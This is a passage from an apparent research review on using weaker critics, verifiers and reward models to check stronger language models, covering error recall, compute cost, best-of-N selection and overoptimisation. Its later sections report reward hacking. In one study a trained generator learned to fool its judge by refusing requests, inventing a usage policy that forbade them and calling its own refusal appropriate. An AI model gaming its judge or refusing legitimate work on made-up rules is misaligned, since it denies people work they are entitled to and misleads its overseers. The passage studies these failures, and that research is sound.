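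Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A checker that works this way can do worse than a coin toss. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it will reject every correct answer and approve about half of the wrong ones, because it will have picked the same wrong option as the generator about half the time. Its average accuracy on right and wrong answers is then about 25%.

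**Stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect.** In maths, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, the test included only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as its checker, so the drop reflects the generator's ability at maths rather than its size. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every checker, including two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

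Weaker generators contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or failed to give a final answer. Stronger ones were more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which left no visible error for a checker to catch. Checkers accepted slightly more of the stronger generators' correct answers, but this increase was much smaller than the fall in recall.

**Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking answers, but not on every kind of question.** On questions of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose almost in a straight line with solving accuracy. On hard maths problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On easy questions, some models that solved nearly everything still differed in how well they spotted other models' mistakes.

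The study also compares GPT-4o with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as filters that discard answers they judge to be wrong. The small model came close to GPT-4o on very easy questions, on very hard ones, and when strong models generated the answers. The gap was small because GPT-4o also helped little in these cases, where neither model raised accuracy by more than about ten points.

The most impressive result comes from the opposite pairing, a weak generator with a strong checker. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Across all the questions, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one. This supports using a checker instead of a larger generator, if the buyer can afford a good checker.

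None of these checkers had been trained specifically as critics, and all are well behind the best models of 2026. Critic training might raise recall at every level of generator strength, but recall might still fall as generators improve, because a critic trained on obvious errors has had little training in finding subtle ones.

### Criticising good answers

In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested written feedback as well as scores. They had 35 models comment on answers of low, medium and high quality from nine tasks, including translation, summarising, conversation, maths and coding. GPT-4 then marked the comments out of ten by comparing them with feedback that people had checked.

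The average mark was 5.14 for feedback on low-quality answers, 4.76 for medium and 4.66 for high. Better answers were harder to criticise, although the drop was only about half a point. The share of errors that human reviewers classed as subtle changed much more, rising from 9% in low-quality answers to 48% in high-quality ones. The most common failings in the models' feedback were overlooking errors and giving poor suggestions or none.

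The study also suggests how f changes. When models received the human-checked feedback on maths and coding problems, they corrected 46.0% of low-quality answers, 40.6% of medium ones and 45.2% of high-quality ones. Errors in high-quality answers were thus about as easy to fix as those in low-quality ones once they had been correctly identified. With their own feedback, models corrected only 13.0% on average, slightly less than the 14.4% they corrected with no feedback. The main difficulty seems to be producing accurate criticism, which a weak critic is ill-equipped to do.

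### Weak critics with strong generators in 2026

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic doesn't have to find the exact error. A general hint, for example that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking, may be enough for a strong model to use what it already knows. They tested this with critics about a quarter the size of the models they critiqued.

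| Test | Critic | Generator | Generator alone | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The critic alone got only 40.0% of the maths problems right, so a model can help with problems it often can't solve. But the gain in maths amounted to two problems out of 60, and the gain in science was also small. The large gain was in following instructions, where a critic can often compare the answer directly with the request.

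It is unclear how much of that gain came from the content of the critiques, because the experiment didn't test the strong model revising its answers without them. It did test deliberately bad critiques, chosen where possible because they had led the model to spoil a correct answer. Given sixteen attempts at each set of instructions, the model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the sets without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with bad ones. In science, by contrast, it did slightly worse with bad critiques than with none. Jin and colleagues therefore show that a stronger model can do better when paired with a weak critic, but only the science results suggest that the quality of the critiques made much difference.

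The value of f also depends on how well the critic suits the generator. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes writing tasks in which an 8-billion-parameter generator received comments from critics with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In one case, the larger critic proposed reworking a story's symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together, but the generator adopted only isolated parts. The generator followed the smaller critic's local suggestions more closely. The researchers picked four such cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is. A stronger generator should be able to carry out more ambitious advice, which would raise f.

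Experiments with coding agents suggest that a critic eventually helps less as the generator improves. In *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol commented on the work of four other models as they carried out long programming tasks. The critic usually helped most where the agent had more failures to correct. Qwen3.8-27B completed 32.4% of the tasks on the hardest benchmark without a critic and gained 8.9 percentage points with one. On a benchmark where it completed 75.3% without a critic, it gained 4.0 points.

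An agent can also be too weak to benefit from a critic. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 completed none of the tasks on the hardest benchmark, with or without comments from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the formula, f was zero even though there were many errors to fix. By contrast, a strong generator paired with a weak critic could probably fix many of its errors if the critic could find them.

A weaker critic may have an advantage over the generator reviewing its own work, because it may have different blind spots. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical questions about images, hiding who had written each answer. Even after accounting for some models being lenient and some wrong answers fooling every model, it found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. This supports using a different model as the critic, but doesn't show that the critic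 should be small.

### Keeping the same critic as the generator improves

A company may train a critic for one generator and then replace the generator several times. Suppose the original generator has 60% accuracy and the critic catches 68% of its errors, with s = 0.2, f = 0.5 and b = 0.2 as before. The critic then adds 11.2 points to accuracy. Suppose the next generator has 90% accuracy and the same critic catches 17% of its errors, the lower figure from Zhou and colleagues. Even if the false-alarm rate s falls from 20% to 5%, the new generator fixes 8.5 answers in every thousand and spoils 9, so the critic no longer improves accuracy.

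The new generator might respond better to criticism, but that would not help with errors the critic never flags. If it fixed every error the critic found and ignored every false complaint, the gain would be (1 − a) · r, or 1.7 points. For the old generator, that upper limit was 27.2 points.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested a similar problem with models trained to judge answers. Most judges trained on current generators' answers struggled with answers from newer generators, while answers from older generators were relatively easy to judge. Continuing to train a judge as new answers arrived balanced its performance on old and new answers better than training it only on answers from weaker or stronger generators. Liu and colleagues' small maths verifier kept working with a larger generator, but that generator was only about two points more accurate than the old one,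 so a larger upgrade would be a harder test.

The company should therefore measure the critic again with each new generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) stresses that the test must use the generator's own errors, because a critic can catch random or planted errors well and still miss the ones this generator tends to make. The test becomes more expensive as the generator improves. If the generator is 95% accurate, someone has to label about 1,000 answers to find 50 wrong ones, and an estimate of the critic's recall from those 50 may still be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

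Running the same critic several times may not help much either. Suppose it misses 30% of errors on average. If each check had an independent 30% chance of missing any given error, only 2.7% of errors would escape three checks. But if the critic always misses the same quarter of errors and catches nearly all the rest, about 25% will escape even after many checks. Several critics that miss the same errors have the same limit.

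Developers can also design the system to limit the damage from false alarms. Mei and colleagues let their critic stay silent, and a separate check blocks comments that the evidence doesn't support. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a formal target for a verifier of mathematical solutions, which is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a small fixed limit. It also recommends giving the verifier more inference compute when the generator gets more, since false intermediate results otherwise accumulate and ruin the run. A small critic's main attraction is that it takes little computation to run, and it will gradually lose that advantage if it needs more and more computation to keep up.

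*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a system that accepts or rejects an answer when a cheap checker's score is clear enough, and otherwise sends the answer to a more reliable and expensive check. This works well for answers that look doubtful. But a strong generator's mistakes often look convincing, so a company using this system would also need to send the expensive check some of the answers that the cheap checker confidently approved.

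## Whether the gain comes from the critique or from extra computing

Critique-and-revise gives the generator a second attempt as well as a critique, and either could explain a better final answer. Best-of-N selection raises the same question, because the generator may write a hundred answers instead of one. A test that compares the system with a single unaided answer can't separate the critic's contribution from the effect of extra computing.

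A fairer test of a critic also has the generator revise its answer without a critique, which shows how much a second attempt helps by itself. Other fair comparisons use the critic's share of the computation to produce more answers from the same generator, or one answer from a larger model.

Studies that compared revision with and without a critique have had mixed results. In Akyürek and colleagues' word-sorting test, comments from a small trained critic helped almost no more than revision alone. In RCO's tests, revisions that followed a trained critic's comments were clearly better than those written without any.

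### The 2021 verifier at full cost

Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier used about seven times as much inference compute to write and score a hundred solutions as the 175-billion-parameter generator used to write one. If one unit is the computation for passing a solution through a billion parameters, and all solutions are equally long, then the costs per problem are

small generator with verifier: (100 + 100) × 6 = 1,200 units

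large generator alone: 1 × 175 = 175 units

With 1,200 units of computing, the large model could have written six solutions and picked the most common answer, but Cobbe and colleagues let it write only one. The small system could have written and scored only 14 solutions with 175 units.

A smaller verifier would have made little difference. Even if the verifier used no compute, the generator would still need 600 units to write its hundred solutions, more than three times the large model's total. Most of the reduction would have to come from writing fewer solutions. Cobbe and colleagues chose a hundred as a relatively modest number that captured most of the benefit, and accuracy kept rising up to 400, which would take 4,800 units.

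The comparison changes if it includes pre-training. Suppose that both models train on X tokens and that people then ask questions which would take Y tokens to read and answer once. By the usual rule of thumb, in billions of operations, the totals are

small generator with verifier: 36X + 2,400Y

large generator alone: 1,050X + 350Y

The small system uses less computation overall until users have requested about half as many tokens as the model was trained on, and more after that. The "30x" result therefore represents a saving in total computation only if the model is lightly used.

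### A second attempt with a weak critic

In Jin and colleagues' experiments with weak critics, the strong model runs twice, once to answer and once to revise, while the baseline runs once. With a 14-billion-parameter generator and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a full round takes 14 + 3.8 + 14 = 31.8 units of compute if the answer, critique and revision are equally long. That is 2.3 times the compute for the first answer, and about enough to run a 32-billion-parameter model once.

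This extra computation improved results only slightly on GPQA's science questions and AIME's maths problems. It helped much more on IFEval, which tests instruction following, raising accuracy from 61.61% to 72.11%.

The strong model never revised without a critique, so the closest substitute is the test that gave it critiques chosen for being harmful. With these, it still scored 68.29% on IFEval, 6.7 points higher than with no second attempt. That is nearly two-thirds of the 10.5-point gain, which suggests that much of the gain comes from trying again.

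This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many questions may have had no harmful critique to choose, so some of the "worst" critiques were probably ordinary ones. The paper also describes choosing the critique from the rounds run so far. After one round there is only one critique, so the best and worst should be the same, yet their scores differ by more than five points. The pattern is similar with four rounds, when there are several critiques to choose from. The model satisfied a set of instructions at least once in 72.33% of cases without critiques, 81.58% with bad ones and 84.64% with ordinary ones.

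The same data can show whether revising an answer is better than writing a new one. The table compares the two methods at equal numbers of answers written by the strong model, so one round of critique and revision counts as two answers. This count does not include the critic's own computation. Each score is the share of questions with at least one correct final answer.

| Answers written | GPQA, fresh answers | GPQA, critique and revision | IFEval, fresh answers | IFEval, critique and revision | AIME, fresh answers | AIME, critique and revision |
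|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 72.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 66.7% | 72.3% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| 16 | 83.8% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

Critique and revision won at every budget on IFEval, never won on AIME, and won on GPQA only at the largest budget.

These scores, known as pass@k, count a question as solved if any of the k answers is right, as if someone could always pick it out. This favours fresh answers here, because there are twice as many of them to choose from. It also makes high scores easy to reach on GPQA, where each question has four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time, but that doesn't help a user who can't tell which guess is right.

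On IFEval the assumption is more reasonable, since a program can check an instruction such as a minimum word count. Even when the better of two fresh answers was always chosen, the model scored 68.0%, compared with 72.1% for a single revised answer. Revising therefore improved the score more than starting again did on this test, but this comparison doesn't establish whether the critic's comments were the reason.

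### Training the generator to do without the critic

If the critic's help could be built into the generator, users would not have to pay for a second attempt. Jin and colleagues tried this with a method they call on-policy critique distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak critic comments on each.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the comment. The developers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful as guidance.
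3. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the question, the comment and the original answer, and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in the answer. The model being trained does the same without seeing the comment, and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities.

The process then repeats with answers from the updated model. For each token in an answer, the training minimises

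Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v without the comment, q(v) is the probability with it, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose that the model would write "metres" with probability 80% and "feet" with probability 20%, and that a comment about units changes these to 30% and 70%. The sum is then about 0.53, and training makes "feet" more likely. If the comment makes no difference to the probabilities, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from that token.

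Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on IFEval from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%. This is about two-thirds of the gain from using the critic directly. The trained model needs only one attempt and no critic. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after six passes through the training questions, then fell to 39.26% after ten. The science test had only 121 questions. Both peaks are also the highest of many scores measured on the test questions themselves, so they probably overstate the gain.

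In this version of the method, the filter in the second step requires reliable answers to identify which revisions are correct, although Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to tasks where such answers may be unavailable. A developer with an answer key could also train the generator on it directly. Without a comparison to that direct training, or a run without the correctness check, it is unclear how much the generator learned from the weak critic and how much from the answer key.

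### Writing more solutions or checking fewer

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of spending a fixed amount of inference compute. In one, the model writes many solutions and the system takes the most common answer. In the other, the model writes fewer solutions, and a verifier checks each one several times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict. The system then averages the verdicts on each solution and keeps the solution with the highest average.

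The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, does the checking, so the cost is proportional to

C = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For the trained verifiers λ is 2, because they go through a solution step by step and write more than the solution contains. A solution with 32 checks therefore costs as much as 65 solutions without any.

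Studies that count only solutions make checking look cheap. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 checks per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues included the cost of the checks, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. They found the same pattern with other models and tests:

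| Model | Test | Compute needed to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
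| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | GPQA Diamond | Not given | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The GPQA test used 64 questions, so a 2.5% gain is at most about two questions.

Voting works better at small compute budgets because each new solution is another chance to reach the right answer. It stops improving at about 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, because more votes don't help when the most common answer is wrong. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only a few times. This explains why the verifier helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

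Once the compute budget is large enough for checks to be worthwhile, the number of solutions should still grow faster than the number of checks per solution. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

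A verifier that checked better would outperform extra solutions at a smaller compute budget. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B needed up to 16 times less computation than the untrained version to reach the same accuracy. A smaller verifier would also reduce the computation needed. If it were a tenth of the generator's size, 32 checks, each twice as long as a solution, would take as much computation as 6.4 extra solutions, compared with 64 for a verifier as large as the generator. Singhi and colleagues only tested verifiers as large as the generator, so their results don't rule out an advantage for a small critic.

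Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays rarely use the same words, so a vote can't choose between them. Extra sampling is therefore a weaker alternative to a critic on tasks like essay writing, but the critic still has to improve the output more than revision without a critique does.

### Adding a small verifier to a vote

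*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a verifier that needs much less computing. The generator, which writes long solutions, has 32 billion parameters, and the verifier has 1.5 billion. The verifier reads only the final write-up, not the reasoning that led to it, and outputs a single score. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem takes about 2.0 × 10^16 operations, and scoring them adds 4.1 × 10^14, or 2%. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the writing took almost 24 minutes and the scoring took 1.7 seconds.

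The researchers tried several ways to use the scores to choose an answer. Suppose that five solutions give the answer 15 and score 0.3 each, three give the answer 12 and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one gives the answer 7 and scores 0.95. Majority voting picks 15, and best-of-N selection picks 7. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and picks 12, which totals 2.4, compared with 1.5 for 15 and 0.95 for 7.

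The table gives accuracy with 32 solutions per question.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

On AIME 2025, the weighted vote was 16.9 points more accurate than a single solution. Of that gain, 14.7 points came from writing 32 solutions and voting, and the verifier added only 2.2. Comparing the full system only with a single solution would overstate the verifier's contribution by nearly eight times.

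Two points is still a large gain for 2% more computation. Montgomery and colleagues report a lead over plain voting of up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025, depending on the number of solutions. Combining the verifier's scores with a vote also beat voting alone for generators of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Used without a vote, the same scores did worse than majority voting on all three maths tests, because a single wrong solution can be selected if the verifier scores it highly. The small verifier is therefore worth using alongside a vote, but not instead of one.

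For comparison, the researchers had Heimdall, a verifier with 32 billion parameters, write out a check of each solution. Checking all 32 solutions once took about 3.1 × 10^16 operations, more than writing them took and 76 times as much as scoring them with the small verifier. Even at Heimdall's most efficient setting, two checks per solution, the small verifier gave better results at any budget below 2.2 × 10^16 operations, or below 22.5 minutes per problem. That many operations is enough for about 35 scored solutions, or eight or nine with two written checks each. Above that budget, extra solutions add little and the written checks give better results.

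The small verifier uses little compute because it doesn't write anything. A critic that writes two or three sentences would use more compute than the small verifier but less than Heimdall, though Montgomery and colleagues did not test one.

### Critiques written in advance

*CritICL* shows how a generator can get criticism without a second attempt. Three small models each attempt about 15,000 training problems five times. GPT-4o-mini then labels the error types in each wrong answer and writes a critique of it. In the simpler version, the system finds the errors most common among small models of the same family as the generator and puts up to five matching critiques in the generator's prompt. The generator answers once, and no critic reads that answer.

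This is how Qwen2.5-72B performed on MATH with critiques and with rival methods:

| Method | Answers written | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1 | 623 | 63.2% |
| Five correct solutions as examples | 1 | 3,788 | 80.5% |
| Majority vote, with examples | 5 | 5,059 | 83.2% |
| Reviewing and revising its own answer | 3.8 on average | 7,891 | 82.5% |
| Five critiques as examples | 1 | 3,928 | 84.0% |

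The critiques matched the vote with 22% fewer tokens. Their lead of 0.8 points on MATH is statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly from the best rival on any of the four other maths tests. The vote used a long prompt with five examples. Without the examples it would need only about 1,800 tokens, but the paper gives no accuracy for that shorter version. The token counts also leave out the roughly 225,000 practice answers and the critiques of the wrong ones, although a developer can reuse those for every later question.

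The generator answers only once, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. The paper tests whether extra text in the prompt does. Across four maths tests, the model averaged 56.8% with five correct solutions as examples and 59.9% with the critiques. When the researchers shuffled the error labels so that the critiques no longer matched the family's typical mistakes, it averaged 57.8%. About a third of the 3.1-point gain therefore remained with poorly matched critiques, and the rest depended on choosing the right ones. This is good evidence that a critique's content can matter apart from the computation it adds.

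The paper's figures also allow a comparison with a larger model. Multiplying tokens by parameters in billions gives a rough measure of inference compute for each question in MATH:

| Model and method | Tokens × parameters | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 72B, no examples | 45,000 | 63.2% |
| 32B, five critiques | 121,000 | 59.2% |
| 32B, majority vote among seven | 174,000 | 58.6% |
| 72B, three correct solutions as examples | 183,000 | 75.4% |

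The larger model scored higher than the smaller model did with critiques, and it used little more than a third of the computation. With three examples, the larger model used about as much computation as the smaller model's vote and was 17 points more accurate.

The 32-billion-parameter model lagged much further behind on MATH than on the other tests. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 93.6% with critiques, while the larger one scored 88.5% without examples and 92.9% with three. On AMC, another maths competition, the corresponding scores were 26.6%, 20.5% and 27.2%. If the prompts for these tests were about as long as those for MATH, the larger model needed about 50% more computation to score about as well as the smaller one. These estimates exclude pre-training, but a company choosing between two openly available models doesn't have to pay for that.

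## What happens when answers are optimised to please the critic

A developer can ask a critic about one answer and act on its comments, or keep producing answers until the critic approves one. If the critic is used only after the generator has finished, nothing has pushed the answer towards errors the critic misses. Selecting for the critic's approval creates that pressure, because the critic may approve an answer that is good or one with a flaw it overlooks. Best-of-N selection chooses among finished answers, while reinforcement learning changes the generator so that it produces approved answers more often. Xie and colleagues' coding system also applies some of this pressure, since it revises its code until the critic's verdict is "correct".

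### The gain from choosing the best of N

Suppose that the quality of a generator's answers follows a bell curve, and so do a verifier's scores. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that keeping the highest-scoring of N answers improves quality on average by

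gain = ρ × E[max of N]

The gain is in standard deviations of quality, and E[max of N] is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The proof splits quality into two parts:

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

G is the answer's quality, P is its score, and Z is the part of its quality that the score doesn't reflect. Choosing the answer with the highest P raises the part that the score does reflect, but Z still averages zero no matter how many answers the system draws.

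If answer quality and verifier scores are jointly normal, the best of 100 answers is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality would pick an answer about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, on average. A perfect verifier would achieve the same gain with about 6 answers.

| Answers written | Gain with a perfect verifier | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Answers a perfect verifier needs for the same gain |
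|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | About 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | About 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | About 12 |

A gain of 1.25 is still worth having, since an answer that far above average is better than about 89% of what the generator writes. But the generator has to write 100 answers to get it, so the whole system can need a lot of compute even if the verifier needs little.

The formula overrates the verifier because it assumes that the correlation holds among the highest scores. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the verifier score it above everything else. A correlation measured on a few hundred ordinary answers would hardly show this. The system would pick a flawed answer whenever one was present, which would happen 1% of the time with 10 answers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

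Reddy M and Karmakar found such a shortfall when they had verifiers choose among short computer programs. One verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the results of running the programs. The formula predicts that it would achieve about half of what a perfect verifier could, but with 4,096 candidates it achieved 32%. In a smaller version of the test, the true score of the chosen program peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell. At 2,048 candidates it was 0.10, compared with 0.83 when the program was chosen by running the candidates. The formula can predict a slow rise but not a fall. It can also underestimate a verifier, as it did for some language-model judges whose correlation was low but whose top choices were good.

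### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this decline at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

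The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the generator normally writes. It equals √(log N − (N − 1)/N), so it grows very slowly with N. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the quality curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

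Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, or about 150 answers. If β is 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. A slightly more robust critic can therefore use many more answers, but the extra gain is modest.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both reinforcement learning and selection. With a smaller critic, quality therefore peaks sooner and at a lower level. The generator's size mattered much less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only two generator sizes. They also used another model's scores as the measure of "true" quality, so the study doesn't show when human raters would have seen a decline.

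They attribute the fall mainly to answers becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

An imperfect critic doesn't always cause true quality to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a critic that scores every answer too high by the same amount but still ranks the answers perfectly. The paper also describes an analysis in which true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, however, calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. A developer can't tell which case applies from the critic's average accuracy alone.

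More training data helps a small critic little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gain each reward model could deliver with up to 8,192 answers. The best gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that relationship were exactly proportional, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. A plain logarithm, which also implies quickly diminishing returns, fitted some of the results almost as well. The tests reweighted or selected existing answers, so they don't cover a generator that learns to produce new answers through training.

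### Training against a fixed judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did train generators, using reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school maths problems. The reward came from a judge that read the problem and the solution, without the correct answer, and said whether the solution was right. The judge stayed the same throughout. These are the results after 150 training steps with judges from the Qwen2.5 family, on problems held back from training:

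| Generator | Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers actually correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78%, 99% | 61%, 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69%, 90% | 61%, 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

The smallest judge in the table ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about a fifth of wrong answers at the start and about half by the end. One wrong answer it accepted was to a problem about three children drawing pictures. The solution correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

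Training with the correct answers as the reward raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had been holding back that generator's improvement. The smaller generator made no clear gain even with correct answers, so the 7-billion-parameter judge may not be the reason its results stayed flat under that judge. The smallest judge is more likely to have caused the smaller generator's fall from 33% to 9%.

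All the judges in the table were at least as large as the generators they trained. Wang also paired the 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from another Qwen release, and accuracy fell from 61% to 46.5%. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a judge is easier to fool when it is weaker than the generator. In Wang's tests the judge's own accuracy seemed to matter more than the gap between judge and generator, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Size was also an unreliable guide across model families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Qwen, Llama and OLMo, differed greatly in how far the same generator learned to fool them.

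*RANGER* (2026), which trains an agent to retrieve information from a graph, found a similar effect of size on a different task. The trained agent did worse than the baseline method when an 8-billion-parameter model gave the rewards. A 24-billion-parameter model led to much better results, and a 128-billion-parameter one added little more. The smallest model also gave the most generous rewards.

A small judge can seem harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, then used them to train generators on general requests. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly learned to get high scores from that judge, while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. With a 4-billion-parameter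 judge that reasoned first, the generator's score from gpt-oss-120b rose very high.

The generator learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare its own refusal appropriate. This fooled the small judge, gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1, which preferred the generator's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The large model meant to measure true quality shared a weakness with the small judge it trained, so anyone who checks a critic only against the model that trained it could mistake this for success.

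Ordinary samples can also fool a judge, without any training. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 programs for each problem, and had another copy score them without running them. In 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, at least one program scored 0.8 or more but passed no more than a fifth of the tests. When they asked a model to write deceptive code, the judge was less easily fooled, partly because most of that code was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, chose better programs overall, and its choices did not get significantly worse with more candidates.

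### Resampling until an answer passes

Some systems keep sampling answers until one passes a check, instead of ranking a fixed set. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this method's accuracy has a ceiling if the check ever passes a wrong answer. Drawing more samples raises the chance that some answer passes without making a passing answer more likely to be right.

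For a single question, the ceiling follows from the generator's accuracy a and the checker's recall r and false-alarm rate s:

ceiling = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

With a = 0.3, r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, 63% of the answers that pass are correct. This is twice the generator's own accuracy, but still below that of a model that gets 70% right at the first attempt, however many samples the generator draws. Halving the share of errors that the checker misses raises the 63% to 77%, while halving its false alarms raises it only to 66%. False alarms were the more serious problem for a very accurate generator that revises its answers, but here a false alarm only leads to another sample, while a missed error ends the search with a wrong answer.

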